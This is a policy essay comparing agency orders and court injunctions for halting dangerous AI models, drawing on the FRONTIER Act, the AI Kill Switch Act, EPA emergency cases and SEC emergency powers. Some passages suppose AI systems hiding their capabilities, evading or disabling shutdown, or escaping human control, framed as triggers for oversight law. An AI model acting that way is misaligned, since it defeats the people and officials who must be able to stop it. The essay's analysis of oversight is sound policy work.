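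The developer can then either ask the secretary to rescind the order or apply for an expedited hearing. The secretary must answer a request to rescind within 14 days. He must lift all or part of the order once the developer has met the stated conditions or the danger has passed. At a hearing, the department must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which use it for suspending a contractor suspected of fraud, treat it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The secretary either presides over the hearing himself or chooses the officer who does.

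To keep the model off for longer, the secretary needs a final order. He can issue one only if the provisional order is still in effect, he has made the full written finding, and either the hearing process is over or the developer did not request a hearing by the deadline. A final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

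The developer can bring an ordinary lawsuit only then, and must file it in the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, which she may do only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges defer less to the agency on law than on facts, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they have decided for themselves what a statute means. A judge could accept every fact in the order and still strike it down because she read "impending" more narrowly than the secretary did. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

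The daily fine of up to $10 million may be less than a large developer earns from its best model in a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. The criminal penalty, which includes a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, probably matters more. It applies to anyone who willfully violates an order or directs someone else to, so a chief executive who told her engineers to ignore the order could go to prison.

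### From day 0 to day 135

The calendar below counts from the day the secretary serves a provisional order. It assumes the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing and the department uses all the time it is allowed. The right-hand column gives the limits on a temporary restraining order.

| Day | Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | With a temporary restraining order |
|---|---|---|
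| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order and the model goes off, with no judge involved | A judge must sign before the model goes off |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy of the order | |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | |
| 14 | | The order expires unless the judge extends it |
| 28 | | Latest date for a hearing before the judge, unless the developer agrees to wait |
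| 40 | The secretary's decision after the hearing is due | |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, and a final order can replace it | |
| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court must have set a schedule | |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the secretary renews it | |

A careful department would sign the final order a day early, because it must sign while the provisional order is still in effect. If it missed that deadline, the model would come back on, because the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

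The developer can shorten the wait slightly by requesting a hearing early, because a provisional order also ends seven days after the secretary decides on that request. A developer that applied on day 0 would be entitled to a decision by day 30, and the order would end by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. Applying on day 8 or later saves no time if the secretary uses the full 30 days. Applying for rescission could be faster, since a developer that had repaired the fault could apply at once and have an answer by day 14, but the secretary makes that decision too.

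If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45 without replacing it, the developer would have lost its model for six weeks. No court can hear an ordinary challenge until there is a final order, so the courts might never review the halt. The public might not learn the details either, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not a provisional order that expires. Congress would know, because its committees must receive a copy of the order within three days and later an explanation of how it ended. The company might also announce the halt itself.

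Courts can hear a constitutional claim in the meantime only if it alleges that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Suppose a developer says that the danger was a pretext and the secretary halted its model because its chief executive had criticized the president. On a plain reading, that is a claim about the secretary's motive and would have to wait for a final order. A court might hear it earlier anyway. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims from court. The developer would argue that the FRONTIER Act was not clear enough.

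The exception may also undo some of the delay the sponsors wanted to impose on developers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed federal officials to stop dangerous mining before any hearing, partly because the mine operator could get a prompt one afterwards. Under that law, officials had to answer an operator's request for temporary relief within five days, and courts could review the result. A developer halted under section 8 could wait 40 days for a decision and longer for a judge. Its lawyers would surely sue on the first morning, arguing that this was too slow to satisfy due process, and ask for a restraining order of their own. The exception appears to allow that lawsuit in any federal court with a connection to the case, not only the one in Washington. A judge might therefore be involved within hours, but she would be ruling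 on the statute, and it could take weeks for anyone to decide whether the model was dangerous.

The length of this wait weakens the argument from unequal harms. The first section's invented example assumed that a judge would end a mistaken halt after two days, so halting first paid off if one alarm in 26 was genuine. With the same costs, a mistaken halt that lasts all 45 days costs $900 million, and halting first pays off only if about 47% of alarms are genuine. If the department admits its mistakes within a week, one genuine alarm in eight is enough.

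Supporters of the bill can reply that they have in mind a much bigger disaster than the example's $1 billion. If it would do $100 billion of damage, halting first is better even when a mistaken halt lasts 45 days and only one alarm in 112 is genuine. That is a fair reply for a model that might escape human control, but a weaker one for a case that barely meets the bill's $1 billion threshold. In either case, it justifies the halt on Friday night but not a six-week wait before any court can review it. A 45-day order might make sense if the department needed the time to investigate, but the department could keep investigating while a judge considered whether the model should stay off in the meantime.

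These dates come from the July text and may change. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's co-sponsors, pressed for a committee vote on amendments in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Neither Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) nor the roundup by Lau and colleagues mentions a change to section 8 in Trahan's November version. This is only weak evidence that the dates are unchanged, because both describe that version briefly.

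### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other July bill gives the decision to the Homeland Security secretary, who would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. He could order a company to slow an AI system down as well as shut it off. According to Politico, the events that could lead to an order include:

- an AI system's efforts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown
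- conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a loss of control over the system

The casualty figure is a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's and the damage figure is a tenth. But the second item on this list appears to apply only after people have died or the damage has happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act on a risk that 50 people will die or suffer serious injury. The first and third items are more useful to an official trying to prevent a disaster because they describe behavior that engineers can observe before anyone gets hurt. Proving that a model disabled its own off switch is much easier than proving that it will cause $1 billion of damage.

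The bill covers less than this suggests. It applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that the company offers to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A reportable incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the July break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does cover unreleased models, though its thresholds would have been hard to meet in July.

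Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident to the department, and a fast-moving attack would be over by then. The department could presumably act on news from other sources, such as the victims. Its cybersecurity agency, which helps companies respond to break-ins, might well hear from victims before the report arrives.

Breaking the bill's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. The ordinary rules would require a company to maintain a working means to stop the system, which it would have to build before any emergency. That requirement would help a judge as much as a cabinet secretary, since neither can enforce a halt that the engineers are unable to carry out.

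The press accounts do not describe an expiry date for a Homeland Security order or a special process for challenging it. If the bill does not address judicial review, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally allow the company to sue immediately and ask for a stay. A company halted on Friday night could then be before a judge on Monday. On this point the Kill Switch Act may be easier on developers than the FRONTIER Act, despite its name and higher fines.

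Either bill could make foreign customers nervous about relying on American models. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new models. A hospital in Germany has little reason to care which secretary, Commerce or Homeland Security, can turn off its software. It might feel somewhat safer if an independent judge had to agree, but it would also suffer if a dangerous model kept running while the judge took two days to decide. This objection therefore counts more against frequent or arbitrary halts than against quick ones.

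### One appointee, little experience and no duty to act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a single cabinet member decides whether to halt a model, whether to warn the developer, who runs the hearing and whether the department wins it. The under secretary who might disagree depends on him for her job. The bill's checks on this power are paperwork requirements, such as written reasons and prompt notice to Congress, and eventual review by a judge.

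Recent experience with another emergency power suggests that court review after an agency acts can be a slow check. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. For decades officials used it sparingly, for events such as storms and sudden outages. Since May 2025 the department has issued more than 40 such orders and extensions to keep aging plants from closing, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running for 90 days, and then it kept renewing the order. More than a year after the first order, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down one of the orders for the plant, holding that the power is only for immediate emergencies.

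The FRONTIER Act uses the same 90-day renewable orders and sends appeals to the same court, but it has stronger safeguards, including the hearing, the duty to rescind and the instruction to courts to rule quickly. Its trigger, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, is also more specific, so a Commerce secretary could not stretch it as far as an Energy secretary can stretch the word "emergency." Still, a secretary who wanted to keep a rival's model off the market could probably do so for months before losing in court. Supporters of the agency route have to think that this is less bad than the delay a judge would cause in a real emergency.

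The Commerce Department has never run an emergency safety program comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration's, though it has some practice with summary orders. To prevent an imminent export violation, its officials can cut a company off from American goods for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first. They have repeatedly renewed one such order, against the Iranian airline Mahan Air, since 2008. But those cases depend on shipping records and ownership, so they don't teach officials how to tell a dangerous model from one that merely makes mistakes. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers, and the under secretary's office would presumably draw on its staff. Still, the secretary could use section 8 before the rules on outside experts exist, since the under secretary has 180 days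 to write them. A secretary who used the power in its first months would lack much of the knowledge that is supposed to justify it.

The most serious weakness may be that the secretary "may" issue an order under the bill but never has to. An outside expert who finds an imminent danger must refer it to him, but only so that he can consider an order, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office. He does not have to reply. The duty to refer also covers only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents to the under secretary, who has no explicit duty to pass the reports on to the secretary.

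A court would be unlikely to make him act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration stop states from using unapproved drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that an agency's decision not to enforce the law is presumptively beyond review. The workplace-safety law lets a worker in danger sue a Labor secretary who arbitrarily refuses to go to court, but Section 8 gives nobody a comparable right. It also closes off other federal powers to halt a model on the same ground, so no other department could step in.

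A secretary is also likely to make the mistake of not acting. If he halts a popular model, he will hear from its customers, its investors and probably the president within the hour. If he waits, usually no harm will follow, because most alarms don't precede a disaster. An agency can act faster than a court only if the person in charge is willing to sign the order. The court route has the same weakness, because Anthropic's draft leaves it to the Commerce secretary to ask the judge for a halt, and he could just as easily never ask. Congress could reduce the problem on either route by requiring him to answer each referral in writing within a day, and by sending the same referral to someone else with the power to act.

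## How fast both routes have worked in environmental emergencies

The argument for letting an agency act first is that it saves the hours it takes to get a judge's order. Air pollution law is useful for measuring that time because section 303 of the Clean Air Act allows both court injunctions and agency orders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used both against plants that it thought were endangering people nearby.

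### One statute with both routes

Under Section 303, EPA may sue in federal court to stop a polluter when it receives evidence that a source of pollution is presenting an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare or the environment. If a lawsuit could not protect the public promptly, EPA may issue its own order, which binds the polluter at once. Before doing either, EPA must consult state and local officials and try to confirm that its information is accurate.

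EPA's order under section 303 ends after 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. If it sues, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows it. EPA can therefore keep a plant shut for at most 74 days without a court's approval. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. An AI law would work much like section 303 if its emergency orders lapsed unless a court confirmed them.

Congress arrived at this arrangement in stages. According to Adashek's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*, the 1970 Act let EPA sue but not issue orders. Amendments in 1977 allowed orders, but they lasted only 24 hours, or 48 if EPA sued within that first day. EPA then had to prepare its lawsuit on the same day as its order, so the order probably saved little work. In 1990 Congress extended the limit to 60 days.

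The government went to court in Birmingham and Louisiana, and EPA issued an order in the Virgin Islands:

| | Birmingham, Alabama | Limetree Bay refinery, St. Croix | Denka plant, LaPlace, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Lawsuit and restraining order | EPA order, then a lawsuit | Lawsuit only |
| Hazard | 16 November 1971: soot and dust pass the federal warning level | 4 February 2021: first of four incidents | 2010: EPA rates the plant's main pollutant a likely carcinogen |
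| Decision to act | Evening of 17 November 1971 | 14 May 2021 | 28 February 2023 |
| Halt | Judge signs at about 1 a.m. on 18 November | Company starts to shut down on 12 May; flare emissions end on 25 or 26 May | None |
| End | 19 November 1971: judge dissolves the order after rain | 12 July 2021: government sues and the company accepts conditions for any restart | 10 March 2025: judge dismisses the case after the government drops it |

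### Birmingham, 1971

In mid-November 1971 the weather trapped factory smoke over Birmingham. Two measurements on 16 November found 722 and 771 micrograms of particulates (soot and dust) in each cubic meter of air. Federal rules called for drastic action at 625 and for the most stringent action at 875. The county health department wrote to 23 companies asking for cuts of about 60%, but the companies promised little in reply. Neither the county nor the state yet had a working power to force them to comply.

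*Another Look at the Air Pollution Crisis in Birmingham* (Walpole, 1974) gives the fullest account of the next two nights. Walpole was the Justice Department's lawyer on the case and wrote partly to defend it. EPA referred the matter to the department early in the evening of 17 November. Over the next five or six hours, the lawyers drafted a complaint, a motion for a restraining order, and a proposed order with specific instructions for each of the 23 companies. They also collected three sworn statements. A doctor said that two straight days above 700 would endanger a significant part of the population, a county official confirmed the readings, and a meteorologist said that the air would stay still for at least another day.

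The lawyers finished the papers at about midnight and took them to Judge Sam Pointer's house at about 1 a.m. He read them, questioned the lawyers and the EPA officials, and signed an order that let the companies wind down over several hours to avoid wrecking their equipment. U.S. Steel, for example, had to stop feeding its open hearth furnaces but could keep them hot. Between 2:30 and 5:00 a.m. the government's lawyers telephoned all 23 companies to explain what they had to do.

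The judge signed the order about eight hours after the referral, and most of that time went to paperwork. An agency issuing its own order would have needed much of the same material, including the readings, the medical opinion and the instructions for each furnace. The judge added at most two and a half hours, between midnight and the first phone call. The county had already spent about a day asking for voluntary cuts.

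Doug Rendleman, a law professor at the University of Alabama, criticized the government for not warning the companies before it went to the judge. Walpole replied that it did not have the names of all their lawyers, that the companies had already ignored a written request, and that formal notice to 23 defendants would have taken too long. His reply is only half convincing, because the government found a telephone number for every company that same night, some of them in the public directory. Someone could have called the companies while the lawyers were still typing, and a plant manager might have caught a mistake in the instructions for his furnaces.

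The weather changed, it rained, and the particulate level fell to 217. At a hearing on the morning of 19 November the government asked Pointer to dissolve the order and dismiss the case, and he did, so nobody ever tested the evidence. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the order and how much from the rain.

### Limetree Bay, 2021

The Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, resumed production in February 2021, nine years after its previous owner stopped refining there. Three days after the refinery announced the restart, its flare, a 230-foot stack that burns off waste gas, sprayed an oily mist over the neighborhood of Clifton Hill. Many residents drink rainwater collected in cisterns, and tests found contamination in 70 of the first 135 cisterns, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021).

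The refinery paused in early April for repairs, but its problems got worse after it restarted. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2021) alleges that on 23 April the gas going into the flare contained more than 565 times the permitted concentration of hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs and can make people ill. Three schools stopped in-person classes. Another release in early May led the governor to activate the National Guard, and on 12 May the top of the flare caught fire and oil from it fell on the neighbors again.

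EPA issued its order on 14 May, two days after the fire and 99 days after the first incident. It had already sent the company requests for information and, on 30 April, a notice of violation for failing to run air monitors that its permits required. The company had asked for an extra 180 days to answer the first request. By late April, with schools closed and the flare far over its limit, EPA probably had enough evidence for either an order or a lawsuit, so the delay came from the agency's own caution.

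The company had already suspended production on the evening of the fire, so the order did not stop the refinery. By the next day the company had shut down every processing unit except one, which it needed for the shutdown itself. EPA explained in one sentence of its 45-page order why a lawsuit would have been too slow. A judge could probably have acted before the company was able to restart.

The order was still useful because, while it lasted, Limetree could not restart without EPA's consent. The company had also stopped voluntarily in April, and its heaviest releases of hydrogen sulfide came after it started up again. The order required Limetree to hire independent auditors, whose reports were due within 42 days, and to send EPA a repair plan within 56 days. That left EPA four days to read the plan before the order expired.

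Stopping a refinery is slow even when the owner cooperates. The government believed that the flare kept emitting until 25 or 26 May, about 12 days after the order.

The government sued on 12 July, day 59, and the same day filed the Justice Department's *Joint Stipulation* (2021), in which the company promised to give 90 days' notice before any restart and to remove the danger first. Both sides then asked to pause the case, so no judge decided whether EPA had been right. Limetree never restarted the plant. EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC* records that the refinery went to new owners after a bankruptcy auction that December, and that the lawsuit was still on hold the following spring. EPA staff left the site only in January 2026, after hazardous petroleum gas remaining in two units had been removed, according to VI Consortium's *EPA Completes Hazardous LPG Removal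 at Port Hamilton Refinery*. The company's finances and damaged equipment probably did more than the order to keep the plant closed.

EPA had used the same power the day before Limetree's order, against the New-Indy paper mill in South Carolina, whose hydrogen sulfide was bothering people for miles around. The government also sued New-Indy before the 60 days ran out, and the company eventually settled and paid a $1.1 million penalty. In both cases the deadline brought the agency to court, as Congress intended.

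### Denka, 2023 to 2025

Denka's plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, made neoprene, the synthetic rubber in wetsuits, and released the chemical chloroprene into the air. EPA rated chloroprene a likely human carcinogen in 2010. The Justice Department emphasized in *United States Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against Denka Performance Elastomer* that more than 300 children attended an elementary school about 450 feet from the plant. EPA did not issue an order; the government sued under section 303 on 28 February 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction three weeks later.

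The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC* shows how a well-funded company can fight such a request. The government had filed sworn statements from nine people. Denka asked for documents and for time to question the witnesses, and a magistrate judge let its lawyers question four of them under oath. The judge moved the date for considering the injunction from June to August, and then to September because the government asked for two more weeks. Denka filed its written opposition in July with 41 exhibits.

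The government spent two years in court without obtaining the injunction or any other limit on the plant. The court scheduled a trial for March 2024, but EPA postponed it while finishing a new rule on chloroprene emissions. Bracewell (2025), the law firm that defended Denka, says its request for a ruling without trial forced that delay. The rule came out in May 2024, and the lawsuit was on hold for months while the two sides argued over whether the rule had made it unnecessary. The Trump administration dropped the case in March 2025. The Justice Department tied the decision to the president's order against diversity programs, and EPA later wrote that the lawsuit relied on "an expansive and improper legal theory".

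The two sides disagreed mainly about the word "imminent". Denka put the cancer risk at 5 in 10,000 for someone who breathed the plant's emissions continuously for 70 years, and argued that this was not an emergency. The government replied that people were already being exposed and that young children were especially vulnerable. If Denka's figure is right and the risk builds up evenly, the two years in court added about 1.4 in 100,000 to each person's chance of cancer. That is a real harm when thousands of people live nearby, but it gave the judge little reason to rule immediately.

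An EPA order would not have helped much. The agency would have had to explain why a lawsuit was too slow to deal with a risk it had identified 13 years earlier. Even if a court had accepted the explanation, the government would have had to sue within 60 days and have the same argument over the science.

### Flint and DCPA: when officials wait

Two other cases involved powers that let EPA act without a judge, and EPA took months to use them.

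In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA issue an emergency order if contaminated water may endanger people whom state and local authorities have not protected. The agency does not have to show that a lawsuit would be too slow. EPA issued its order to the city and the state on 21 January 2016. By then Flint had gone back to buying treated water from Detroit, and the president had declared an emergency.

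EPA's independent inspector general reported in October 2016 that the agency's regional office had the authority and information to issue the order in June 2015, seven months before it did. The regional staff had believed that the steps Michigan was taking barred them from acting, but the inspector general disagreed because the state's response was inadequate. The office was also used to leaving drinking water to the state, and an emergency order would have amounted to accusing the state of failure. A clearer statute might have settled the legal question, but officials would still have had to be willing to embarrass a state government.

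The second case concerned DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions. It can disrupt thyroid hormones in a fetus, which may lead to low birth weight and impaired brain development. EPA asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for more safety studies in 2013. A crucial thyroid study was due in 2016, but AMVAC didn't deliver it until August 2022. In May 2023 EPA published an assessment that found serious risks to pregnant farmworkers. It then spent more than a year considering whether protective clothing or longer waits before workers returned to the fields would be enough, and decided they would not. On 6 August 2024 it immediately suspended all uses of DCPA, the first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years.

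Pesticide law includes safeguards for the manufacturer. An emergency suspension lapses after 90 days unless EPA begins the formal process of canceling the product. The manufacturer can ask for a quick hearing and can also go straight to a federal district court, which decides whether the suspension was arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act would keep most such claims out of court for up to 45 days. AMVAC did not fight the suspension and soon gave up its registration.

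The DCPA delay is partly defensible, because a ban would hurt farmers who had no good substitute, and EPA wanted to know whether a milder measure would work. But the manufacturer had the most important evidence for years. A Commerce secretary would face a similar problem if he relied on AI developers to report what their models did in private tests. EPA could at least suspend a product for missing data, and briefly did so with DCPA in 2023.

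### How companies challenge an order

Some statutes let a company challenge an EPA order in court immediately, and others do not. Two court decisions set out the main possibilities.

Superfund, the 1980 law on toxic waste sites, lets EPA order a company to clean up a site that may pose an imminent and substantial danger. The company cannot challenge the order in court until EPA tries to enforce it or the company finishes the work and asks to be reimbursed. If the company refuses, EPA can sue to enforce the order, or clean up the site itself and sue for the cost. At the time of the case, a judge could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day and up to three times the cost of the cleanup, but only if the company had refused willfully and without sufficient cause.

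General Electric argued that the threat of these penalties forced companies to obey without a hearing. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that a company could refuse to comply and EPA would then have to prove its case to a judge before the company paid anything. General Electric also argued that an order lowers a company's share price and raises its borrowing costs as soon as investors hear of it. The court held that those losses alone did not entitle a company to a hearing before EPA issued the order.

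This reasoning fits an AI halt poorly. A company that refuses to dig up contaminated soil leaves things as they are while it waits for a judge, but a developer that refuses to switch off a model might be prolonging an attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's executives could also go to prison for defying the order. The government would have a stronger argument under *Hodel*, the dangerous-mining case, which involved an urgent halt.

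*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) is more favorable to the company. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled part of a small lot in Idaho with dirt and rock to build a house. In 2007 EPA ordered them to restore the land, which it considered a protected wetland, and refused them a hearing. On the government's reading of the law, they could be fined up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they could sue right away, because the order was final and nothing in the Clean Water Act took away the ordinary right to challenge it.

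Congress can still postpone lawsuits against agency orders if it does so clearly, as it did for Superfund and as the FRONTIER Act would. If the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention court review, *Sackett* would be the best precedent for a developer that wants to sue immediately after being ordered to halt.

Parties that can sue early may still wait years for a ruling. The Sacketts won in 2023, almost 16 years after EPA's order, when the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover their lot. General Electric sued in 2000 and lost ten years later. Most companies that receive an emergency order negotiate instead of suing. While the Denka case was under way, Adashek wrote that it might give a higher court its first chance to rule on section 303, but the case ended before that happened.

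### How often EPA uses these powers

Adashek found 16 uses of section 303 between 1971 and 2023, or about one every three years. Ten began with an EPA order and five with a lawsuit. Her description of the remaining one, a 1983 asbestos hazard in Arizona, does not make clear which route EPA took. She counts Denka among the orders, but the docket shows it was a lawsuit. The list covers only the uses she could find, though Bloomberg Law's *Biden EPA Sends Early Signal of Tough Pollution Enforcement* (2021) likewise reported that EPA had invoked the shutdown power only "a handful of times" before Limetree. Staff who circulated EPA's *Initiation of Administrative and Civil Action Under Section 303* hoped it would "encourage greater use" of the section.

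Emergency suspensions of pesticides are even rarer. Drinking-water orders are more common, and EPA issued them to Jackson, Mississippi, in 2020 and Clarksburg, West Virginia, in 2021. EPA had issued more than 1,700 Superfund orders by the time of the General Electric case, but these are a routine way to get a company to pay for a cleanup, and few require anyone to stop doing business.

EPA's restraint should reassure people who fear that an agency with a shutdown power would use it constantly, but the Energy Department showed no such restraint in ordering old power plants to keep running. The EPA administrator, unlike the Energy secretary, must sue to keep an order in force, and knowing that a judge will soon see the evidence may discourage weak orders. This explanation is uncertain, because an administration that badly wanted to keep coal plants open might have sued anyway. EPA's staff have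 also had little practice with shutdown orders, and an official who signs one in an AI emergency may never have signed one before.

### Hours, days and years

In four of the five cases, the longest delays came before anyone decided to act. In the Denka case, they came during a dispute over evidence, which an order would only have postponed. The one judge whom the government asked for an overnight ruling gave it in an hour or two. This is weak support for the court route, since it comes from a single night 55 years ago and relies on the account of the government's own lawyer. But no case on Adashek's list clearly shows a disaster that happened because a judge took too long.

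A judge as fast as Pointer would also make the choice of route matter less. If the judge in the first section's invented example takes two and a half hours instead of two days, the damage builds up evenly, and one alarm in ten is genuine, waiting for her costs about $5 million on average. Halting first, as the agency route does, costs about $2 million. The agency route's advantage falls from $64 million to about $3 million.

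The assumption that damage builds up evenly fits particulate pollution in Birmingham much better than it fits an AI model. Particulates harm people gradually and eventually wash out in the rain, but an escaped model may do most of its harm in a few minutes, and that harm does not fade when the weather changes. Even a judge as fast as Pointer could be too slow to stop it, and so could an agency that spends six hours preparing its papers.

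Stopping a model is also much quicker than stopping a plant. The steelworks took hours to wind down and the refinery took days, so another hour or two with a judge hardly affected when the pollution ended. A developer with a working off switch can stop a model on its own servers within minutes, so the legal steps account for most of the delay. Stopping copies that other people have already downloaded is more like the DCPA case, where EPA had to reach every farmer who had a container of the chemical.

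The cases also differed greatly in how easy the danger was to prove. In Birmingham three witnesses and a few numbers were enough, because federal rules had already set the level at which dirty air became an emergency. At Limetree the pollution was visible as oil on an EPA employee's windshield. Denka's chloroprene was invisible, estimates of its danger were disputed, and two years passed without a court decision. An AI emergency could be as urgent as Birmingham and as hard to prove as Denka, and EPA has had no case of that kind. Officials could make such a case more like Birmingham by agreeing on danger thresholds in advance, keeping draft orders ready and finding witnesses who already know the model. This preparation would save time whether they asked a court for an injunction or issued an order themselves.

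## What securities cases show about hearing only one side

A fast order does no good if it is wrong. Supporters of the court route expect judges to refuse weak requests, while supporters of the agency route expect officials who know the field to make fewer mistakes. EPA has used its shutdown powers too rarely to show whether either group is right. The record of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, is a better test. The SEC regularly asks judges for emergency orders and issues its own, in both cases often before hearing from the target.

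### Four emergency powers

When the SEC thinks a fraud is under way, it can sue in federal court and ask for a temporary restraining order without telling the people it accuses. The order usually freezes their money, because defendants who hear of the lawsuit can empty their accounts within hours. The judge can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company and looks for its remaining assets.

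The SEC can use the second power without going to a judge. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it, and it doesn't have to accuse the company of anything. In March 2020 it suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, a small company with no connection to the video-call service, because investors seemed to be confusing the two. After a suspension, brokers generally can't resume quoting a lightly traded stock until one of them has filed fresh information about the company, so some of these stocks never trade normally again.

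The third power is the temporary cease-and-desist order. Since 1990, section 21C of the Securities Exchange Act has let the SEC order a firm to stop a violation while the agency's own case against it continues. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the SEC must first find that the violation is likely to do significant harm, such as using up investors' money, before that case ends. It must normally give the firm notice and a hearing, but it can skip both if it decides they would be impracticable or against the public interest. The order binds the firm as soon as it is served. The U.S. Code gives the firm ten days to ask the SEC for a hearing and, after the SEC's decision, ten more to ask a federal district court to set the order aside. The power covers only firms in regulated lines of business, such as brokers and investment advisers.

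In an emergency the SEC can also change the rules for the whole market for up to ten business days, extendable to 30 calendar days in total. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, it banned short selling in the shares of 799 financial companies. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and officials feared that short sellers were pushing banks toward collapse. The SEC had to amend the order within days, partly so that options dealers could keep hedging. The ban expired on 8 October. By the end of the year Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, thought that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission would not do it again. Nobody had misled the SEC. It guessed badly in a panic, as a judge might well have done, and the expiry date kept the harm fairly small.

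| Power | Who decides | What it can stop | How long it lasts | How often the SEC uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order and asset freeze | A federal judge | Almost anyone the SEC accuses, and anyone holding their money | 14 days, then an extension or a preliminary injunction | Probably a few dozen times a year |
| Trading suspension | The SEC | Trading in one company's shares | 10 business days | Roughly 300 companies a year in 2017 and 2018, many of them dormant |
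| Temporary cease-and-desist order | The SEC | A violation by a regulated firm | Until the SEC's own case ends | Rarely |
| Market-wide emergency order | The SEC | A practice across the whole market | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days with extensions | In a few crises, including 2001 and 2008 |

The first figure in the last column is a rough estimate. An SEC lawyer told a judge in 2023 that the Salt Lake City office, one of the agency's smaller offices, had sought emergency relief in Utah's federal court at least seven times in ten years. Larger offices presumably do so more often.

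### Why the SEC still goes to a judge

The SEC acts without a court more often than with one, but nearly all the orders it issues alone are trading suspensions, which do little to stop a fraud in progress. Suppose an unregistered promoter is selling fake bonds and wiring the proceeds to Cyprus. The SEC can't suspend trading in the bonds because they don't trade on any market, and section 21C doesn't reach the promoter because he is not a broker or an adviser. But a judge can freeze his accounts and those of friends holding the money for him, and his bank will obey.

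The SEC often goes to court partly because Congress lets it do so little alone. Even when a large public company under investigation is about to make an extraordinary payment to its executives, the SEC has to ask a federal court to hold the money, initially for 45 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal statutes.

Even when the SEC can issue an order itself, it tends to go to a judge. In February 2009 it accused the Texas financier Allen Stanford of running a fraud that involved about $8 billion in certificates of deposit. His brokerage was registered, so the SEC could have used section 21C against it. Instead it went to a federal judge in Dallas, who froze Stanford's assets and appointed a receiver. Stanford's companies included a bank in Antigua, and an order against the brokerage would not have covered the money held elsewhere.

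Going to a judge also delays the SEC very little. In the two cases below, one judge ruled two days after the SEC filed its request and the other on the day the SEC announced the lawsuit. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court gave the agency another reason to start in court by holding that people the SEC wants to fine for fraud have a right to a jury trial. The ruling did not affect the SEC's power to suspend trading or issue temporary cease-and-desist orders.

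The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce secretary far more power to act alone than the SEC has. He would have less reason to ask a judge for an order, so the SEC's record doesn't show that he would seek one.

### The DEBT Box freeze

DEBT Box was a cryptocurrency business in Utah that sold "node licenses", which buyers expected would earn them digital tokens. The SEC believed the business had cheated investors out of nearly $50 million, according to Fortune (2023). On 26 July 2023 the agency filed a sealed lawsuit against 18 people and companies, including DEBT Box and iX Global, a firm that marketed the licenses. It also named ten others whom it did not accuse of wrongdoing but thought might hold some of the money.

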